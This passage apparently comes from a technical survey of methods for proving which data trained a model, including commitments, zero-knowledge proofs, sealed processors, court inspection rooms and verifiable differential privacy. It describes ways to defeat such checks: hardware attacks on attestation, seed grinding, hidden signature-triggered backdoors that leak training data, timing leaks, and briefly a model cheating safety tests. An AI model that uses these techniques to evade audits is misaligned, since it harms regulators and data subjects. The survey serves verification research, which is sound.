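*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats forging as a fundamental limit on proofs about which data a trainer used, and argues for controlling what models produce instead. One of its examples is an image model that produced pictures of SpongeBob even though its openly licensed training data contained none. Controlling outputs might satisfy a copyright owner, but it wouldn't satisfy a patient who refused to let the hospital use her chart at all.

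The best protection against a false denial may be for the trainer to commit to its transcript early. Data forging happens after training, when the trainer has the real checkpoints. The hospital could forge a different transcript for each patient who complains, each using other patients' charts. If it had published a commitment to its transcript before the first complaint, at most one version could match that commitment. A transcript that appears only after a complaint is weak evidence for the denial, even if it passes a replay.

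### An order the trainer can't choose

Fixing the order of the data in advance makes denial even harder, because under Choi and colleagues' rule the hospital can't drop one chart from the list without invalidating its old checkpoints.

The random order that ZkAudit uses also matters because the order of the data alone can stop a model from learning or produce behaviour that isn't in the dataset. Thudi and colleagues attribute this finding to earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues.

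The verifier needs to see only salted hashes or commitments, but it has to trust the hash function and, where the scheme uses one, the source of random numbers. Forbidden or invented charts can also have a fixed order, so the verifier still needs evidence of where the records came from.

### Records signed by their sources

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a private digital key. The trainer would then prove, without revealing the records, that each one has a valid signature from a different person. This would prevent the trainer from secretly including several copies of one person's record. They haven't built such a system, and they describe making it efficient as an open challenge.

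Signatures could also help with the hospital's actual claim. If each patient signed her chart together with a statement of consent, the hospital couldn't include a chart from someone who had refused. Together with a proof of the whole training run, these signatures would come close to establishing what the regulator wants to know.

The regulator would have to trust whoever issues the keys, because a hospital that issued them itself could invent patients. It would also have to trust the charts' contents, since a patient can sign a chart with a wrong diagnosis. If a patient later withdrew her consent, her old signature would still be valid, so the proof would also have to check a list of withdrawals. The proof could hide the signatures, but a public list of the hospital's registered keys might reveal who its patients were.

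### Datasets certified by an authority

An authority could certify the whole dataset instead of asking every patient for a signature. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes such a system for language models. The authority, such as a healthcare institution, puts its records in a hash tree and signs the root together with a description of the dataset. It gives the records to a company, which fine-tunes a model on them. With each of the model's answers, the company sends the user a proof that links the answer to the signed description.

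The proof uses the change in each layer's weights during fine-tuning, ΔW, and a list of numbers v, which the company derives by hashing secret values tied to the signed description. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

B = ΔW · v

If the changes are (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) and v is (4, 1, 2), then B = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The company proves in zero knowledge that it calculated B correctly, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that the authority's signature is valid.

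Namazi and colleagues present this as evidence that the model couldn't have reached its weights without exposure to the certified data. But the calculation works for any change in the weights, so a company with a valid signature could train on other data and calculate B from the result. Their security proof covers forged signatures and false arithmetic, but not this substitution. They suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would bring back the computation needed to prove every step.

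Namazi and colleagues report that, without that addition, making a proof took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on a laptop for models with 8 to 32 layers, though a comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 122 seconds.

ZKPROV hides the records from the model's users but not from the company, which receives all of them. Namazi and colleagues also note that it has no formal protection against someone who learns about the data by asking the model many questions. Users must trust the authority to certify only genuine records. If the hospital certified its own charts, the regulator would gain little assurance. An ethics committee could certify them instead, but it would first have to check the charts and consent forms. That would disclose the records once, to one body, whereas every new replay verifier would need to see them.

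### Comparing two hidden datasets

The methods above start from the trainer's records. Sharma's protocol starts from somebody else's, such as those of a bank that suspects a company of training on its customers' data:

1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data.
3. After the training, the company proves that it calculated each step correctly from the committed data.
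4. For each training record, the auditor checks a proof that the record is in the bank's dataset or that it isn't.

The auditor learns which positions in the company's dataset hold the bank's records, and so how many there are, but not their contents. In tests on a public dataset about credit card customers, the protocol identified every record taken from the bank's share and flagged no others. Each comparison added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. For the hospital's 40,000 charts, that would come to about 800 megabytes and three minutes.

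The hospital's regulator could instead use a list of charts from patients who had refused, and the hospital would prove that none of its training records was on the list. Neither side would have to show its records to the auditor, whereas searching Liu and Sharma's tape requires someone to have both the tape and the text.

The auditor has to trust that the bank's list is genuine and complete. The protocol also needs a trusted setup, which creates public numbers from a secret. In commitment schemes of this type, anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. The company also has to cooperate, and one that stole data might do so only under a court order.

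The comparison probably also has a privacy weakness. It works only if the bank's copy and the company's copy of a record give the same value, so the two sides can't use separate secret salts. Someone who could guess a record might therefore be able to confirm the guess, as with an unsalted hash. A small change to a record could also hide a match, because the two copies might no longer give the same value.

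The protocol currently handles only linear and logistic regression. Proving a training step took up to about three seconds, and checking it took half a second. A more serious problem is that the company commits to its data twice, by column for the proof of training and by row for the comparison with the bank. The protocol doesn't ensure that the data is the same both times, so a dishonest company might train on stolen records and submit clean ones for the comparison. Sharma names closing this gap as the highest priority for future work.

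## Can sealed hardware or a guarded room do the replay?

A verifier that replays training on its own machines ends up with a copy of the records. To avoid this, it can run the replay in a place that records may enter but not leave. That might be a sealed part of a processor, where only an agreed program can read the records, or a locked room with an offline computer. This is still an ordinary replay, so it takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust whoever built and whoever guards the hardware or room.

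### Replaying inside a sealed processor

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run a program in a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys the machine's operator never has and detects tampering with that memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. Nvidia has extended the same protection to its GPUs and the cables between them.

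The hospital and the regulator could use such a machine as follows:

1. They agree on a replay program, and both read its source code.
2. The machine loads the program. The processor hashes what it loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. The hospital sends its charts and checkpoints, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
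5. The program checks the data against the hospital's earlier commitments, draws some segments at random, replays them and compares the results with the checkpoints.
6. It signs the word "passed" or "failed", releases it and erases everything else.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. If the replay program has a bug that prints part of a chart in an error message, the processor will run that code as written.

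The regulator learns no more from replaying 20,000 steps this way than from replaying 20, so it could have the program repeat the entire run. That would catch the 40 forbidden charts even if the hospital had put them all in one batch. Or the hospital could train the model inside the sealed machine in the first place, so the attestation would cover every step without any replay.

The program can also compare the charts with other private data. The regulator could send in an encrypted list of the patients who refused, and the program could search for their names, so it would find their charts even if the text had been reworded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement, in which several parties give one agreed program access to their encrypted data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted some versions of it with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined,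 a non-profit that builds privacy software, but for confidential safety tests, not for replaying training.

### How much does sealing slow the training?

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

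| Model | Ordinary step | Sealed step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, with 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations inside each GPU ran as fast as before. The delay came from encrypting the data the GPUs sent one another at every step. Replaying 5% of a run at the 13% slowdown would take the regulator about 5.7% of the original computing time.

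Choi and colleagues' tests of declared data need only the model's losses, so the slowdown for running a finished model is a better guide to how much these tests would slow down. Asad and Grunseid measured that slowdown at 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Results for the older H100 chip vary too. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a slowdown of 4% to 8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2% when many requests arrive at once.

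These figures may not hold for the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Nvidia's sealed mode blocks the fast route by which GPUs in different servers normally exchange data, so the data must detour through both servers' main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time this takes. They expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to remove the detour once the hardware supports it.

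Sealing may also keep a replay from matching the original run exactly. The sealed mode switches off a feature for sending data to several GPUs at once, and some software then uses different routines. If these add numbers in a different order, a sealed replay of an unsealed run will show small rounding differences. The hospital could avoid this by using the sealed mode for the original training too.

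### Who can break the seal?

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. Current server processors encrypt the same data identically each time they write it to the same memory address, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to this regularity. Fixing it requires changing the processor.

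Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with a stolen attestation key might be able to sign a statement that the agreed program had run when it hadn't.

The machine's location matters because the hospital could try to forge a "passed" result if the machine is there, and someone at the regulator's office could try to read the charts if it is kept there instead. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness.

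The hospital and the regulator could rent a machine from a cloud company that neither of them controls. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these physical attacks better. But the cloud company can reach the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design treats the company's software as untrusted but assumes the company won't attack its own chips.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) already assumed that an owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's attestation. Shavit proposed inspecting chips afterwards, because most hardware attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. A device that sits between the memory and its slot may leave less evidence, since the owner can remove it before the inspector arrives.

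Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, and there are few chip makers to choose from. A hospital and its regulator can probably accept that. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is a bigger obstacle between rival states, and they propose zero-knowledge proofs instead. A Chinese inspector has little reason to rely on a signature that depends on an American company's secret key. Shavit suggests open designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, so that outsiders can look for back doors.

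### The inspection room

Guarded rooms are already in use in copyright lawsuits. Authors and publishers suing AI developers want to know whether their works are in the training data, which the developers treat as trade secrets. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), by the law firm Sterne Kessler, identifies OpenAI's September 2024 agreement in Tremblay v. OpenAI as one of the first sets of rules specifically for inspecting training data. Parties to other cases have borrowed from it. Most such agreements follow the procedure that lawyers already used for inspecting secret source code.

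As Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported, the authors' representatives had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office and use a computer with no network connection. The rules that the two sides proposed in Bartz v. Anthropic's *Joint Stipulation* (2025) are similar, and they are very detailed:

- Inspectors sign a non-disclosure agreement, show photo identification and sign a log on each visit.
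- They may not bring in phones, cameras, computers or drives.
- They may take notes, and may list the files or items they find, but may not copy any of the data into the notes.
- Anthropic may watch them to prevent copying, but only from outside the room.
- If they need an extract for court, they save it in a "Print Request" folder. Anthropic then has five business days to supply it or object.

A guarded room protects against theft because no copy of the data leaves the building, but the inspectors can still read it. If the regulator's staff inspected the hospital's charts this way, the hospital would still break its promise that nobody outside would read them. Each print request also shows the trainer which evidence the inspectors have found.

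These rooms are for searching, and nobody has to rerun training in them. Anthropic's computer was to come with Python and four packages for handling data and text. The inspectors could ask for more software, but the agreement doesn't provide for a replay, or for hashes or any other way to tie the files on the computer to the run that produced the model. The authors had to trust that Anthropic was showing them the right data.

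Courts sometimes decide that inspection in a guarded room isn't enough. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for an AI developer to hand over training data to the other side. The judge had the parties file a security plan under seal to protect the dataset from hackers.

### What went wrong in the OpenAI case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. They proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in one room in San Francisco, where the publishers could search the data themselves.

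In a motion for sanctions that July, the publishers, whom the court papers call the News Plaintiffs (2026), counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results stored on one of the two virtual machines set aside for the publishers. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching by the time they reported this, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or file names.

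OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says that The Times requested a change to the machine's setup, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive The Times was wrongly using for storage, and that The Times only needed to rerun its searches.

After the sandbox, the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. The publishers now allege, based on an OpenAI employee's April 2026 testimony, that OpenAI could have run such searches all along. Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of their motion. The publishers want the court to make OpenAI pay costs including the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion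 seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent.

Whoever is right, the publishers had to work on machines run by their opponent, OpenAI. They couldn't rule out that a crash was deliberate, and OpenAI couldn't easily prove that it was accidental.

Later in the same case, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million of its users' conversations with ChatGPT and used an AI tool to remove private details. The tool made over 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the result unusable. Redaction would be even worse for a replay, because removing a name or a date from a chart changes the gradient, so the replayed step would no longer match.

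### A facility that both sides trust

Two states that don't trust each other face the same problem as the publishers and OpenAI, but have no judge to appeal to. Interest in solving it grew in 2026. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

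Shavit's 2023 proposal is an early design for checking such an agreement. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory and hashes it. The trainer keeps the copy, and only the hash goes where an inspector will find it. The trainer must later produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Unlike proof-of-learning, this design records the hash during the run, before the trainer knows what it will have to explain.

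Inspectors can check a random sample of chips. If 2% of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run and each of those logged at least one hash, checking 114 random chips gives a 90% chance of finding one, by the same arithmetic as for false segments. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

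The replay takes place in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage:

1. The trainer gives the verifier hashes of its settings, checkpoints and training data.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to replay.
3. The trainer brings the actual data to the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster replays the segments and checks that the result agrees, within a tolerance, with the weights that the chip logged.
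5. It reports only that the trainer passed or failed. A failure leads to an investigation.

To choose segments, the verifier may need to know how far apart the checkpoints are. Shavit suggests the trainer could prove those distances in zero knowledge. Replays match best on the same type of chip, so each type might need its own cluster.

The trainer has to believe that the cluster can't leak, and the verifier has to believe that nobody has rigged it to output "passed". A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

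| Where the check takes place | What the trainer has to trust | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed processor at the trainer's site | The chip maker and the agreed program | The same, and that the trainer hasn't attacked the hardware |
| Sealed processor at the verifier's site | The chip maker, the agreed program, and that the verifier hasn't attacked the hardware | The chip maker and the agreed program |
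| Inspection room run by the trainer | The inspectors' discretion | The trainer's choice of data and the tools it provides |
| Jointly trusted facility | That nothing leaks from the building | That nobody has tampered with the machines |

### Later proposals

The later proposals keep the facility and suggest ways to make it trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centres keep registers of what their chips do, so that a jointly trusted data centre could repeat some of the work and, ideally, reveal only whether the declared work was correct. The paper warns that this could require new hardware or very strict security, because governments might consider the information as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. A government that took this view might refuse to bring its data to any shared building, however well guarded.

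*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies more on the chips, which would run only approved system software. Nobody could switch this restriction off without leaving evidence, which could come from the chip itself, a sealed case around the server or video cameras. Detecting tampering is a more modest aim than building an unbreakable chip, and probably more realistic after the attacks of 2025.

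A replay confirms what happened in a declared run, but the trainer may also have carried out an undeclared one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers data centres that keep verifiable records of nearly everything they do. Their operators could use these records to show that no large unverified training run took place there. After an incident, such as a model trying to cheat on its safety tests, the records could also help investigators work out what happened.

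All of these are designs. Shavit calls the 2023 version a high-level solution with open problems, including finding a replay check that a determined state couldn't fool.

### What a one-word answer can reveal

The word "passed" seems too short to disclose anything. For a plain replay of honest training, that is nearly true, because the verifier could have predicted the answer. Information theory measures what a yes-or-no answer reveals, in bits, as

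H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the answer is "failed". The answer gives the verifier about 0.08 bits of information on average if it expected a 1% chance of failure, and one bit if it thought both answers were equally likely.

But once the transcript has passed, Shavit's verifier can also compute any function of it that helps establish whether the trainer followed the agreed rules. As with ZkAudit, a regulator could use this to ask about one person, such as whether a particular woman had sepsis, and the one-word answer would disclose her diagnosis.

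Someone can extract a whole record by asking several yes-or-no questions. Each answer can halve the possibilities, so 21 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one of the 1.2 million possible short records of date of birth, sex, blood type and outcome.

An inspector could also hide a query about the data in a program that looks harmless. For example, the program might replay a segment correctly but take an hour longer if a certain patient is in the data. The facility could prevent this by releasing every verdict at a fixed time. Nvidia's sealed mode also restricts precise timers to limit leaks through timing.

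Besides limiting the number of questions, the trainer can protect itself by reading every program before its data enter the facility. Shavit, however, sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret. A trainer that doesn't know how the verifier will examine its transcript can't prepare a fake that passes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also keeps some of its methods secret. But a trainer that can't read a test can't tell whether the test is copying out its data one bit at a time. The two sides could appoint someone to read the secret tests in confidence, but both would have to trust that person.

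## Can privacy noise be checked without being revealed?

A sealed facility can keep patients' charts from the regulator, but the hospital still sells the finished model, and buyers can test its weights for traces of a particular patient. The usual protection is to add random noise during training, so that no single chart has a clear effect on the weights. The regulator may want proof that the hospital really added the noise. Replaying the training is a poor way to prove this, because the replay requires the noise, and anyone who has the noise can subtract it.

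### What the noise promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of an algorithm. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's chart. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an insurer tests whether a woman's chart was in the model's training data, and the test comes out positive 1% of the time when it wasn't. If ε is 0.55 and δ is 0.00001, the test can come out positive at most about 1.73% of the time when the chart was in the data, because e^0.55 is about 1.73. If ε is 2, the limit is 7.4%. If ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the calculated limit is above 100% and doesn't restrict this test.

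The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The trainer picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record.
2. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise z to the sum. The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
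4. It divides by the batch size B and moves the weights.

In symbols:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − (η/B) · (Σḡᵢ + z)

Clipping limits what one patient can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual privacy analysis as a game. The attacker knows the settings and the contents of every record, but not whether the dataset includes one particular chart. The trainer runs a step and gives the attacker the noisy update, and the attacker guesses whether the chart was included. The analysis then adds up the leakage over all the steps, so it already covers releasing every noisy checkpoint. It also covers releasing Adam's running averages, because they are computed from the noisy gradients.

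DP-SGD would let the hospital give the regulator its whole chain of checkpoints with a known limit on the privacy loss. It would also weaken the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues, which rely on the traces of individual charts that the noise hides. A test that averages over many charts might still work.

But the privacy analysis assumes that the noise stays secret. It usually also claims a stronger guarantee because the attacker doesn't know which records were in each batch. A replay transcript reveals both the noise and the batch membership. The replay also needs the records themselves, which noise in the weights cannot protect.

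### How a replay undoes the protection

Suppose a batch has three charts, C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. For one weight, the clipped gradients are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4. The hospital draws noise of 2.3, so the released sum is 3.7.

An attacker who knows the second and third charts can compute their contributions and subtract them, leaving 3.0, which is the first patient's contribution plus the noise. That remainder is only about 1.6 times as likely if she contributed 0.7 as if she contributed nothing, so the attacker learns little.

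To replay the step, a verifier needs the seed, the number the computer used to generate the noise. With the seed, it can regenerate the noise, 2.3, and subtract it to get 1.4. If it also knows the other two contributions, it can subtract those too and get the patient's exact contribution, 0.7. Doing this for every weight gives her whole clipped gradient, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct her chart.

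A verifier that has all the records can compute the 1.4 and subtract it from 3.7 to get the noise. By doing this for many weights, it can check that the noise has the right spread without needing the seed. But this only helps a verifier that has already read the records.

If the regulator has neither the seed nor the records, the hospital can cheat. A sum of 3.7 could just as well be 2.9 plus noise of 0.8. Leaving out the noise might make the updates suspiciously small, but the hospital could add convincing noise and then subtract it over later steps.

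A developer has a reason to leave out the noise, because noise makes models worse. In experiments reported in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier was 92% accurate without noise, 72% with ε = 8 and 53% with ε = 2. Noise can also be left out by mistake. The paper cites an audit by Chourasia and others that found one component of Apple's differential privacy system running with the protection switched off.

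### Why outside tests can't settle it

The regulator could attack the finished model and see how much it leaks. This can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm one, since a better attack might find more leakage. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an audit measured ε = 1.6 for a model with a theoretical limit of 8, so the true leakage could have been anywhere in between.

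Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove a stronger result. They consider an auditor who may send a training service any datasets it likes and inspect the models that come back. A dishonest service can hide a switch in its program:

1. The program looks for a digital signature in a fixed part of the input.
2. If the signature is valid, the program ignores the privacy rules and returns a model trained without noise, or even the data.
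3. Otherwise, it trains with the promised noise.

Only someone with the secret signing key can make a valid signature, so the auditor will practically never trigger the switch and will get the same kinds of answers as it would from an honest service. The same trick works for a finished model that answers questions. The model could return its training data to anyone who sends a signed input. As long as unforgeable signatures exist, no number of outside queries can establish any differential privacy guarantee.

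The regulator therefore needs evidence from the training itself. The trainer must not be able to predict the noise before it has fixed its data and settings, or it could choose convenient values. The noise has to stay hidden from the verifier, who could otherwise subtract it. The trainer also has to prove that it used this noise in every update.

### A seed that neither side chooses

Shamsabadi and colleagues met these requirements in 2024 with a zero-knowledge proof and a seed made by both parties:

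1. The hospital commits to its charts, and the two sides agree on the settings.
2. The hospital picks a secret random number k and sends the regulator a commitment to it.
3. The regulator picks a random number r, signs a hash of r and the commitment, and sends the hospital r and the signature.
4. The hospital computes the seed s = k ⊕ r, where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ.
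5. It trains the model and proves that every batch and every noise value came from s, and that it clipped each gradient correctly.

If k is 1011 and r is 0110, then s is 1101. The hospital can't control s because it fixed k before seeing r. The regulator knows r but not k, so every seed looks equally likely to it. The regulator also takes part in every attempt, so it would notice if the hospital kept restarting to get a seed it prefers.

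The system took about 100 hours to produce a certified model that was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.55. Its benchmarks cover only linear and logistic regression, so the proof didn't have to cover training a deep network. The system also requires the two sides to exchange messages throughout, and *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) notes the heavy communication load this creates. Only the auditor who took part can check the result, because the commitments depend on that auditor's key.

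### One small proof for the whole run

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) is a system that removes the need for an auditor during training. At each step, the trainer proves that the records belong to the committed dataset, that it computed and clipped their gradients correctly, and that it added the right noise. Each new proof also covers the previous one, so the whole run needs only a single proof of about 4 kilobytes, which anyone can check in 2 to 5 milliseconds.

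Making the proof takes much longer. The table shows the measured times for 20 batches of 32 pictures on one processor core. The last column scales these times up to the hospital's 2 million uses of a chart, assuming a chart takes as long as a picture.

| Model | Weights | 20 batches | Hospital's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 1.9 days |
| Small image classifier | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 7.9 days |
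| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 187 days |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the older system could miss a violation in the middle of a run because it certifies only the whole run. That criticism seems unfair, since the older system's proof also covers the clipping and noise in every step. The newer system's more convincing advantages are that its proof stays small however long the run is, and that a violation is detected at the step where it happens. This is useful when several hospitals train a model together and each has to prove its own updates before the others accept them.

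The seed is a weaker point. The trainer commits to k, as before, but replaces the regulator's random number with a hash:

s = k ⊕ H(Com(k) ∘ context)

The context includes the step number and the dataset commitment. The hospital can't predict the hash, but it can try thousands of values of k in private and publish only the commitment that suits it best. Abdolmaleki and colleagues reply that each attempt would require a complete proof. But training takes far less computation than proving, so the hospital could train with many seeds and prove only the best run.

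The suggested extra precautions are therefore important. The trainer could publish its commitment before training begins, and the hash could include an outside random number, such as one from a later block on a blockchain. That would again make the noise unpredictable when the hospital commits to k.

The way the system generates noise may also leak. It uses the Box–Muller method, which turns two evenly distributed random numbers, U₁ and U₂, into two values from a bell curve:

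z₁ = √(−2 ln U₁) · cos(2πU₂)

z₂ = √(−2 ln U₁) · sin(2πU₂)

If U₁ is 0.5 and U₂ is 0.125, both noise values are about 0.83. To make this easier to prove, the software looks up the sine and cosine in a table of 256 angles. Unless it interpolates between entries, each pair of noise values can point in only 256 directions. An attacker who knew the rest of the batch could subtract a guess at the patient's gradient from the released update and check whether each pair of values in the remainder pointed in one of those directions. With thousands of pairs to check, a wrong guess would soon fail. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that such approximations raise δ only slightly, but that argument wouldn't hold for noise with so few directions.

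### A sealed processor that watches ordinary chips

Ge and colleagues avoid most of the cost of a proof by using a trusted execution environment. Many servers already have a main processor with this protection, but older graphics chips don't. In their system, the ordinary graphics chip does the heavy calculations while the sealed processor handles the noise:

1. The graphics chip computes and clips the gradients, averages them and commits to the result.
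2. The sealed processor secretly decides whether to check this step. If so, it recomputes the average from the same records.
3. It releases the seed for this step's noise, and both chips apply the same noisy update.
4. If every check passes, the sealed processor signs a certificate for the final model.

The trainer learns the noise, but too late to adapt the gradient to it. The regulator sees only the certificate. The checks run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

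The two chips round differently, and clipping can magnify the difference. The system therefore tolerates small errors, but it keeps a running total of those it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large. For GPT-2, a trainer that exploited the tolerance throughout a run could gain the equivalent of about ten faked steps before it faced at least a 95% chance of being stopped.

Checking 10% of the steps slowed the fine-tuning of GPT-2 and RoBERTa by 4.4% to 14.9% compared with ordinary DP-SGD on the same graphics chip. Running everything on the sealed processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. Both language models are small by current standards.

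When the system checks 10% of training steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching a trainer that fakes 50 steps. Each check took much longer for an image classifier, so Ge and colleagues tested lower rates. The chance falls to 92% at a 5% rate and 64% at a 2% rate.

They chose 50 because faking fewer steps hardly helped. They tried three ways of steering the private model towards one trained without noise. With 50 faked steps, the results improved by less than a point on every task but one, where they improved by about 2.3 points. Membership inference attacks worked no better than on honestly trained models. But faking 120 steps was sometimes worthwhile, and raised the image classifier's accuracy from 72% to 85% at ε = 8.

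Those attacks aimed at accuracy. A trainer that wanted to expose a patient could do far more damage, because it could fill the whole average with information about her. If M of T steps are false and the dataset has N records, Ge and colleagues calculate that ε could in the worst case grow by a factor of about

√(1 + (M/T) · (4N² − 1))

For the hospital's 40,000 charts and 20,000 steps, one falsified step could multiply ε by about 570, and the system would have only a 10% chance of catching it. The hospital has little reason to falsify a step, since it already has the charts and wants an accurate model, but an employee who wanted to smuggle records out inside the model might have a reason to. The trainer also owns the sealed processor, so the physical attacks on such hardware apply here too.

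### Checking the result instead of the steps

Bell and colleagues changed the training method to make it easier to verify. Their method works for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, so a verifier can check that the trainer got close to the minimum by confirming that the gradient there is nearly zero. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and the trainer reports w = 3.01, the gradient is 0.02. The check takes one calculation, however many steps the trainer took.

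The training runs in phases. For the hospital, the first would use 20,000 charts, the second 10,000, the third 5,000 and so on, for 16 phases. In each phase, the trainer:

1. finds the weights that minimise the loss on that phase's charts, with an extra term that pulls them towards the previous phase's result;
2. commits to those weights and proves in zero knowledge that the gradient there is close to zero;
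3. runs a protocol with the verifier that produces committed random noise, and adds it to the weights.

The pull grows stronger with each phase and limits how far one chart can move the minimum of the loss, so the trainer can add less noise. The proof covers about one gradient per chart in total, and one noise value per weight in each phase. DP-SGD usually uses each chart many times and needs fresh noise at every step.

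Bell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST's 60,000 digits, with a model that decides whether a digit is a zero. Verification took about three hours on a laptop. They compare this with 100 hours for the 2024 system, which they describe as an MNIST result. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that figure for CIFAR-10, so the comparison is rough. The new method does require verifying fewer gradients, 60,000 compared with about 225,000 for 55 steps of DP-SGD with 4,096 pictures per step.

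Verification takes less work than training only if work is measured by the number of gradients computed. Finding the weights took less than 20 seconds on a graphics card, because this step doesn't need cryptography. The hospital could probably accept a three-hour check, and its own might be quicker. If each chart held 512 numbers, proving 40,000 gradients at the measured 0.109 seconds each would take about 73 minutes.

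The network figures are less certain. Bell and colleagues estimate from shorter tests that verification over a 100-megabit connection would take under seven hours on a slower laptop. They also report total traffic of 132,237 gigabits, which would take about 15 days to send at that speed, so one of these figures must be wrong.

The design would let any patient check the proof if it had a trusted public source of random numbers, but the implemented version doesn't offer this. A bigger restriction is the type of model the method can handle. Because a deep network's loss has many local minima, the method could cover only the last layer, with the rest trained on public data.

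The same idea can certify deletion. If a patient withdraws her consent, the hospital starts from the old weights, finds the new minimum without her chart, proves that the gradient is nearly zero on the remaining charts, and adds noise. The result is statistically close to what retraining without her chart would have produced. This requires a stricter kind of convex loss, but the hospital doesn't have to prove a new training run.

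### A promise about reconstruction

*PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) proves a different guarantee, called PAC privacy. It assumes that the sensitive data are a random draw from a known distribution. The guarantee holds if no attacker who sees the noisy result can produce something close enough to the original data with a probability above a stated limit. PAC privacy often needs less noise than differential privacy, but it doesn't guarantee that each patient's chart has little effect on the result.

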